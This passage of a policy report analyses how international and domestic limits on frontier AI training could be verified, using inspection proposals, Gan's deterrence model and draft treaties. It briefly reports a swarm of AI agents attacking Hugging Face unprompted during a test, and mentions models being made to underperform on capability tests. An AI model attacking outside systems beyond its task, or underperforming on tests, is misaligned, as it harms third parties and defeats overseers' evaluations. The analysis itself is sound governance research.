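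The kind of training matters if, for instance, an agreement allows work on safety but not on general capabilities. A power meter cannot show which kind is under way, but a person who reads the developer's plans might be able to tell. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip use, question employees and visit data centres. They could use this access to check whether companies follow restrictions on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, or on post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. Governments would look for hidden projects by comparing chip sales with the computing power that companies declare.

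The article argues that this needs no new technology. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues had been more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford. They thought rules on computing in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Countries would have to install special verification hardware and set up a data centre that all sides had checked.

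The two disagree mainly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training would work almost as well as ordinary training and that algorithms might improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover without exposing it. AI Frontiers would let inspectors see almost everything, arguing that rival governments can steal most of it anyway.

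A government that expects some theft may still refuse to hand over everything else. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq and the interwar powers gives reason to expect this. Inspectors at declared companies would also learn little about a secret military programme, unless missing chips or a whistleblower led them to it.

### Serving users without training

Inspectors could try to make data centres unsuitable for training instead of watching every job. Answering users in text requires much less communication between groups of chips than conventional training does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. Inspectors could verify this with cameras and by checking the network equipment, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods if an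 agreement is needed soon, although it could interfere with services that produce images or video.

Clymer doubts that existing prototypes would slow training much. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of this work is running the model, which a data centre designed to serve users can do well. A developer might be able to do the rest on some hidden chips.

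Clymer proposes three stricter measures and thinks that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms.

| Measure | What it would have to achieve | State of the technology, according to Clymer |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that chips are busy with declared work | Account for more than 95% of computing or memory | Probably practical, but no robust demonstration |
| Erase the chips' memory | Remove hidden models every few minutes | Possibly impractical |
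| Recompute a sample of answers | Leave less than 0.01% of traffic for hidden data | Prototypes leave about 1% |

The third measure would have to become about a hundred times as precise. Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, but in a later note expected developers to build some within a few months. If the measures worked, inventing training methods that avoided them would probably take at least a year, though AI systems that were good at AI research might do it much sooner.

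Governments could convert every declared data centre in this way under a halt, but under a partial limit some would have to keep their fast links for lawful training. The parties could confine that training to a few heavily inspected sites and convert all the others. Inspectors would then have to measure the amount and kind of training only at those few sites.

Neither arrangement would reveal undeclared chips, which may matter more under a halt than under a partial limit. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would have trouble overtaking companies that could lawfully train with 100,000, but it could take the lead if those companies had stopped training.

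## How long an AI pause can deter a secret advance

A hidden training run matters most if it leads to a breakout, a violation that gives one party a decisive advantage before the others respond. The response window is the time in which the others can still respond effectively. Gan's model, used earlier to illustrate the prisoners' dilemma, connects the length of this window to how much monitoring an agreement needs, and explains why the window shrinks during a pause.

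The model has two countries, a leader and a follower, and begins when the leader's AI systems can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe before then. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

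If both countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A mutual pause of 12 months, with safety research continuing, reduces it to 27 percent, and a pause of 24 months reduces it to 7 percent. These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second country continues until it finishes too, the chance is 79 percent even after a 24-month pause, compared with 99 percent for a race.

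### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. The further behind the follower is, the more it can learn from the leader, so diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower gains quickly at first, then slows as less remains to copy.

Suppose the follower's own research advances it by a units a month, the gap is G units, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

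ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

For example, suppose both countries advance by one unit a month and the follower is six units behind. If about 0.2 of the follower's monthly unit comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (units) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.7 |
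| 12 | 0 |

The 12-month figure and the six-month lag both come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Some evidence supports the six-month lag if the United States leads and China follows. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Its developer, Moonshot, claimed it was comparable to the best American models.

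A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the United States. Epoch AI found an average lag of about seven months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese companies make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

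ChinaTalk suggests that following may be worth somewhat more than that, because a company that waits a few months can also buy training data for less and copy methods that others have tested. But the evidence on distillation is scarce. Epoch AI also dates models by public release, which may understate the American lead by about two months, since American companies often use their best models internally first.

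ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months is close to Gan's 12 but does not confirm it, because the two measure different things. ChinaTalk estimates how far China would trail an advancing leader if China could not learn from that leader. Gan's figure is the time a follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped, while still learning from it. In both analyses, learning from the leader matters a great deal.

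If anything, the 16-fold gap in computing power suggests a shorter catch-up. In Gan's model, four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would do its own research at 25 percent of the leader's speed, rather than the 13 percent in Gan's calibration. In a version that uses 27 percent, with diffusion reduced to match, the follower catches up in 9.1 months.

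The leader can influence both sources of the follower's progress. Gan finds that catching up takes 13.5 months instead of 12 if the follower's own research slows by a quarter, and 14.9 months if the rate of diffusion halves. The United States is already trying to do both. American companies have tightened their defences against distillation, and a Commerce Department rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres since November 2026.

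China's own research depends partly on such chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Moonshot expects its major releases to come at least 12 months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

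Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the defences against distillation to take effect sooner, because they hinder the refinement of existing models. Losing remote computing would hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models more. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its recent gains. If Moonshot is right, blocking distillation will add less to the catch-up time than these estimates imply. China might also demand an end to the chip controls in return for joining an agreement, which would shorten the response window as the agreement began.

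### The price of deterrence

Suppose both countries have agreed to pause. Let m be the monitoring intensity, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if there were one. If discoveries happen at random, the chance that inspectors fail to discover such a programme during a response window of w months is e^(−mw).

A cheater gets T if nobody finds out in time, and R, the payoff from an open race, if the other country does and restarts. A country therefore complies, and gets C, if

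C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a secret advance:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

With Gan's payoffs of T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, the logarithm is 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors must take at most 31 months on average to discover a secret programme.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to join. If a unit of m costs each country η, joining is better than racing only if C − ηm is at least R, or

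m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country would accept an intensity above 1.5/27, or 0.056. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires an intensity of 0.032, which lowers each country's payoff from the agreement by 0.86, to 1.64. That is still more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With less time to respond, the countries would need more monitoring than they are willing to accept. The critical window applies to a breakout by either country. Gan derives the follower's window from its catch-up time but assumes a 12-month window for a secret advance by the leader.

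### Deterred, but likely to succeed

At the minimum intensity, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret advance in time. A cheater would have a 68 percent chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0. That averages 2.5, the same as for complying, so the inspections are enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

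If a government has misjudged its rival's payoffs, and the rival values sole control of AI more than Gan assumes, the rival might attempt a breakout, which would probably succeed. To keep the chance of success below 10 percent with a 12-month window, m would have to be at least 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even if both countries spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 percent of the time.

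An agreement can therefore satisfy Gan's conditions and still fail the Nitze-Baker standard, which requires inspectors to discover a significant violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. Gan's conditions are about whether a country would choose to cheat, and a cautious government might want protection in case its rival makes a bad choice and cheats anyway.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both countries keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore closes the same gap faster.

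| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a secret advance, but the monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race. A five-year pause, which the AI Futures Project proposes in its Plan A, would therefore need much better terms than those in the example.

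Gan assumes that computing power grows throughout the pause. If the agreement also stopped the installation of new chips, and inspectors could enforce this, the window would not shrink in this way. Limiting both training and the chips available for secret violations could then prolong a pause more than limiting training alone.

The next table shows how other changes affect the date. The last two rows cover countries with equally capable AI, where any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. For these rows, Gan assumes that a breakout succeeds only when it reaches a decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress.

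| Change to the example | Window needed (months) | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | 12.0 | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 | 4.4 | Never |
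| Equal capability, 12-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal capability, 6-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | 6.0 | Never |

With monitoring at half the cost, Gan's 36-month pause would end before a breakout that began after month 31.8 could succeed.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader has little need for diffusion, so it does not slow down as the gap closes. It makes up a six-month lag in only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would shorten the window needed to about 3.4 months, which would allow an agreement to begin.

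Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. In Gan's simulation, requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the agreement game, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then have less to gain by cheating and can spend more on monitoring. The agreement lasts longer unless checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

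A date like month 18.9 is less certain than its precision suggests. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs and fitted the progress model to a scenario, and the results come from a single working paper. The game also leaves out false alarms, which shortened agreements in the earlier examples, and the secrets that inspections expose. It covers one period between reviews, so the countries cannot punish cheating by withholding cooperation in later periods. Doubling the length of the full-speed race to 36 months barely changes the date, but the date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring.

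Another uncertainty is what makes a breakout decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the follower then has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts, passes it and finishes first at month 39.6. The date of month 18.9 applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it before the race ends. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout fails even if the leader doesn't respond in time.

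### When restarting is too dangerous

In Gan's example, a country that discovers cheating restarts because an open race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. If the chance of catastrophe with both countries advancing were above about 53 percent, instead of the assumed 40 percent, the race would be worth less than 0.6, and the compliant country would do better to wait and let its rival win.

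A rival that understood this could cheat without fearing discovery. More inspectors would not help, because the compliant country would not act on what they found.

When Gan replaces the scenario's assumed risks with simulated ones, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at the start of the pause, because an open race at that point carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4, so the countries would somehow have to get through the first six months without deterrence.

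But a less dangerous race makes cooperation less valuable. If the leader's full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the threat to restart is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from the pause that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would stop after 5.3 months.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on security hardware for AI chips, are more optimistic about the effect of danger. They argue that a cheater who is discovered restarts a race that may destroy both sides, and so brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to remove. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. If U is the value of winning the race, P the chance of catastrophe in a race, and q the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, a country complies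 when

U × (1 − P) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as complying and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country complies as long as its chance of winning by cheating first is below 74 percent. If winning is worth twice as much as complying, that limit falls to 56 percent, but a one in three chance of catastrophe raises it to 75 percent. Quick detection keeps the cheater's chance close to 50 percent, because the other side can restart before falling far behind.

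In this model, more danger always strengthens the agreement, whereas in Gan's it can remove the threat that enforces the agreement. The models differ because Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, so a country that has been cheated has no reason to hold back. They acknowledge that governments would probably prefer being conquered by other humans to being destroyed by AI. A government with that preference might let a cheater win a sufficiently dangerous race, and the cheater might expect this.

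The injured country must also be able to restart quickly. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only verify how countries use their chips with agreements that require chips to block prohibited work. With verification alone, the injured country can return to the race as soon as it discovers a violation. If chips enforce the rules and one country secretly disables the controls on its own, its rival's chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, unless a violation could become decisive within hours. However, verification alone leaves large amounts of computing power always ready for a sudden and very dangerous race.

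A partial limit can help in the same way, because companies that are still training models have working clusters and experienced staff. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovery and restart makes cooperation end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A halt that forced companies to rebuild their training clusters could easily cause such a delay, although dismantling the cheater's clusters would also slow the violation.

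### Slowing down alone

A leading country can also slow down without an agreement. Gan shows that if the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, the follower never overtakes it, because diffusion stops once the gap has closed. But the gap shrinks whenever the leader advances more slowly than the follower. The next table uses the simple example in which both countries had been advancing by one unit a month, and the follower continues without restraint.

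| Leader's new pace | Catch-up time if it halts after one year (months) | Catch-up time if it halts after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a month | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | Already overtaken |

A leader that halves its pace stays ahead but loses about 40 percent of its catch-up time within two years. If it then agrees to a mutual pause, its window at the start will be only slightly longer than the 6.89 months the example requires, and growing computing power will soon shorten that window further.

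This qualifies ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on American companies' inputs would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The lead would probably shrink less than the companies' computing power, since each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one. Chinese companies would also have fewer new advances to copy. Gan agrees that the leader can slow down a great deal without being overtaken. But staying ahead requires a much smaller lead than having enough time to respond to a breakout does.

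Slowing down unilaterally can increase the danger. In Gan's simulation, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But when a follower is also racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows most near the end and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous AI with less safety research.

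Governments may also disagree about how much of a lead is enough. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that fear of China affects the answer more than measurements do. Gan's critical window gives a number in principle, but that number depends on payoffs that no government has stated and that fear would also influence.

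### Allowing both countries some progress

Gan models a complete pause, so applying the model to a partial limit is this report's extension, not a result from the paper. Permitted training could make monitoring more expensive, because inspectors would also have to measure that training. If the cost of monitoring doubled, the window needed would rise to 13.8 months. Both windows start at 12 months, which would be too short for the agreement to begin. The agreement can begin only if the cost rises by no more than 74 percent.

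But permitted progress also means that a cheater has further to go. Suppose each country may advance at the same slow pace, including what it learns from the other. If the leader advances by v units a month, a follower that cheats takes ln(1 + δG/(a − v))/δ months to overtake it. If v is at least as large as a, the follower never does. Suppose also that a breakout by the leader is decisive once it has gained 12 more units on a follower that keeps to the permitted pace.

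| Permitted pace (units a month) | Time for the follower to overtake (months) | Time for the leader to gain 12 units (months) | Highest monitoring cost at which an agreement can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.74 times Gan's figure |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 1.83 times |
| 0.10 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 1.93 times |
| 0.15 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 2.05 times |
| 0.25 | Never | 16.0 | 2.32 times |

A permitted pace of 0.15, about a seventh of the original speed, would be just enough to offset a doubling of the monitoring cost. So a partial limit can cost more to monitor than a pause without being harder to sustain.

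However, permitted progress probably also makes compliance more dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 10 percent under a complete pause to 11 percent at the permitted pace of 0.15, an agreement with doubled monitoring costs could no longer start. If that chance were 20 percent, the countries would need a window of 13.6 months even if monitoring cost no more than under a complete pause. According to the table, they would have that window at a pace of 0.15 but not at 0.10.

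Growing computing power also weakens the protection. At a permitted pace of 0.25, the follower cannot overtake at first. After a year, its research would be twice as fast, and it could overtake a leader still advancing at 0.25 in about 14 months, or a stopped leader in about eight. Better algorithms from permitted training could speed this up.

The limit on pace also has to count progress the follower makes by learning from the leader. If the agreement limited only each country's own training, the follower could lawfully copy the leader's progress and narrow the gap, much as it does when the leader slows down alone. A complete pause avoids part of this problem because the leader produces nothing new to copy, but the follower could still study what the leader had already built.

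### What rivals learn about each other

Monitoring may also reveal how capable each country's AI is, which affects how dangerously the countries race without an agreement. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose how much to invest in safety. Investing more makes a disaster less likely but slows the state down, and the winner's investment determines the risk for both.

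If the two states learn that they are far apart, both can compete less, since the leader is likely to win anyway and the follower has little chance of catching up. If they learn that they are close, each has a strong reason to cut back on safety to get ahead. During the Second World War, the United States did not know how much progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

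Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small performance advantage improves a state's chance of winning. In one version of the formula used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, an advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 98 percent chance if it is 20. They find that disaster is less likely when both states' capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive.

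Gan finds that parties to an AI agreement have the least time to respond to cheating, and need the most monitoring, when their capabilities are nearly equal. But if that monitoring shows how close they are and the agreement then fails, they may race more recklessly than if they had known less. Inspectors would reduce this risk by checking only whether prohibited training is taking place, without measuring capabilities.

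Even detecting that a rival has stopped can have mixed effects. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop only if the other does too. If each learns very slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for too long before the other followed.

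With faster detection the firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, because it can keep advancing until it sees that its rival has stopped. When the firms are also unsure whether the other would ever stop, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm loses less by waiting. An agreement to stop on a common date could reduce this problem, provided each side believes the other will actually stop then.

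## Proposed limits on frontier AI compared

The main proposals for restraining frontier AI would all let some AI training continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs worldwide. The AI Futures Project would slow development by agreement with China, or within the United States alone if China refuses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would let companies keep training models but make them wait before using each new model to help build the next.

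The table compares MIRI's draft treaty, the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026, and one of the AI Futures Project's options for the United States, which reserves most computing power for other uses.

| | Draft treaty | Reserved computing power | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Spending more than about 5% of computing power on private work to improve models | Using a powerful new model for AI research in its first 60 to 90 days |
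| Still allowed | Existing models and smaller runs | Slower development | Training, as long as safeguards keep up |
| Who checks | A coalition led by the United States and China | Independent auditors inside the companies | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the companies |
| Covert continuation | Linking small clusters, or secret research | Passing off work on capabilities as something else | Using the new model early and calling it testing |
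| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then cyber operations or seizure of chips | Larger reserved shares if models improve too fast | A block on training or using the model |

### A cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

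The draft partially limits AI training by prohibiting one class of training runs, much as the 1963 test ban partially limited nuclear testing by prohibiting tests everywhere except underground. But the 1963 treaty banned the tests that were easiest to detect, whereas a training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 80 H100s for a year, too few for satellites to find.

The draft would therefore let owners keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, perform 2 × 10²³ operations a year. They could pass the approval threshold of 10²² in 18 days without approval, but would need five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The chip rule is therefore much better at preventing violations of the ban than of the approval requirement. A violator could still link five such clusters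 and reach 10²⁴ in about a year, if linking them didn't reduce their efficiency.

The ban is strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

Developers can build better models without exceeding a compute threshold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below the amounts developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, it would take about 18 months for a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations to match a run of 5 × 10²⁴ today, or four years if the treaty also restricted research. Developers can also let a model compute for longer before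 it answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) considers this method in relation to MIRI's draft.

For this reason the draft treaty also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations and rely on whistleblowers. MIRI explains that members could not fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere, including in countries outside the treaty. These rules face the same problem as the biological weapons ban, because permitted and forbidden research may use the same equipment.

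If members suspected a violation, they could demand an inspection within 24 hours. The response would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, the coalition could destroy the hardware. Countries outside the treaty would face the same measures if they moved towards superintelligence. The coalition's technical body could change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected.

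At first the council would consist of the United States and China. Its threats would therefore be more believable against a small country than against either founder. Perkovich and Acton saw the same weakness in a ban on nuclear weapons.

### Four ways to slow American companies

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed four options that the US government could apply without an international agreement. They spent less than a week on the options and consider them tentative.

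| Option | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside users |
| Reserved computing power | At least 70% serves outside users and at least 25% goes to published safety research |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago |
| Limit on risk | No company may run more than a 1% existential risk per month |

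They would start with the simplest option that fits the danger and move towards the limit on risk, which they think would work best if assessors could apply it competently.

The second option leaves 5 percent of a company's computing power for private work on capabilities. For a company with 100,000 H100s, that is still enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Accurate auditing is also important because this share is so small. If a company secretly moves one percentage point of its computing power from serving users to capabilities, the users' share falls only from 70 to 69 percent, but the capabilities share grows by a fifth.

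Auditors would also have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. Lifland and colleagues' proposal would avoid most of this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would have to let its competitors benefit from work it had funded alone. The market-sharing cartels Stigler described discouraged secret discounts in a similar way.

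If safety work must be published, researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a company's best algorithms so as not to reveal them. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it if the work doesn't add much to capabilities. In their projections, they assume the full 25 percent would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent devoted to them directly.

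The government would also measure the capabilities of each company's internal models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models perform badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to detect this, partly by training the models further on the tested tasks and using AI to review the company's research.

The limit on risk is much harder to apply objectively. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would reach 40 percent in 17 months. Lifland and colleagues chose 1 percent because they think a lower limit may be impossible to meet while staying ahead of China.

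A company could break this rule by withholding evidence that its models had misbehaved, without training anything in secret. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think corruption would be easier to expose under a rule about computing power.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

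In September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, as some banks do with regulators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed.

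Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. They would also have to undergo mandatory tests, admit evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. If capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safety, the law would allow the model's training or use to be blocked.

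How much the waiting period would slow development depends on how companies use the time. If a new generation takes six months and work on it cannot start without help from the previous model, waiting 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait, the delay is smaller. Amodei's period is much shorter than the nine months Lifland and colleagues suggest.

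While it lasts, the waiting period bans one use of one model. A record of that model designing its successor would therefore prove a violation, regardless of how much research it had done. But if companies may use the model for tests, safety research and monitoring, they could again give innocent explanations for its activity. Lifland and colleagues would like such exceptions to their nine-month rule, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

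No satellite or power meter could reveal this kind of violation, because a company could commit it in a declared data centre with lawful chips. The rule depends on evaluators who can read the company's records. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says companies have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full access that employees have. He also doubts that a determined company would find risk reports hard to manipulate. If he is right about access, even cooperative companies face the problem that Coe and Vaynman described between states.

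Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it would wait longer if safety or security had not improved enough, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter of what he wants the law to require.

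### Whether a halt is easier to check

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would separate the problem of enforcement from his other objections.

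Lifland and colleagues think a pause would be the easiest of their options to enforce within the United States. As with the rocket launchers, finding one instance of the banned activity would prove a violation. They think the government could require such a pause now, with almost no preparation.

They are less confident about an international pause. A government can tamper with data centres and supply chains in ways that a company probably would not, so auditors alone might not be enough. If the two countries had not prepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. With preparation, they could convert data centres into ones that can serve users but not train models, although Clymer's doubts about existing prototypes apply here too.

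A halt in training also needs rules on research, as MIRI's draft shows. Pacing by compute shares needs measurements that a halt does not need, but it leaves researchers at declared companies, where auditors can question them and see their work.

The Institute for Progress prefers a rule that takes effect only if AI research becomes automated enough to pose serious risks. The government would first specify the dangerous activities and their thresholds. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift computing power and staff to other work, such as serving users and developing new applications. This rule would avoid the drawbacks of early restraint, but a company could delay it by hiding how much of its research was automated.

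Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill would ban a level of capability, so inspectors would need a way to recognise superintelligence, ideally before it was fully built.

### Secret projects and open collapse

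Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international proposal, would allow some progress during a slowdown so that researchers could use better models to study safety. It favours publishing all AI research, including training code and algorithms but not finished models. Each country's regulators could then see what the other country was doing, and companies would have less reason to pay for improvements that their rivals could copy.

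Open research would also help secret projects. One Plan A author estimates that 38 percent of progress would leak to them in a usable form if all research were public, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. The plan therefore relies on keeping chips out of secret projects and on slowing algorithmic progress.

A colleague estimates that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. That would be about 100,000 chips by the count Koopmanschap and Barten used. Hiding that many would be difficult but perhaps not impossible.

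Even so, the same author considers collapse of the agreement a larger danger than secret cheating. He gives about a 20 percent chance that, within ten years, a secret project overtakes the lawful ones or is on course to do so. Another author gives about a 50 percent chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously weakens over the same period. If the yearly risk is constant, that is nearly 7 percent a year, or 29 percent over five years. The first author thinks a successful secret project would be slightly worse than collapse, but not by enough to offset its lower probability.

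These estimates are personal judgements about an agreement nobody has tried, and the two dangers overlap. A government may leave because it suspects its rival of cheating, so some of the 50 percent may come from secret projects or false alarms about them. Still, the estimates are a reason not to judge an agreement only by how well it can be verified. Even a halt that was very easy to verify could fail because governments tired of the sacrifices it required.

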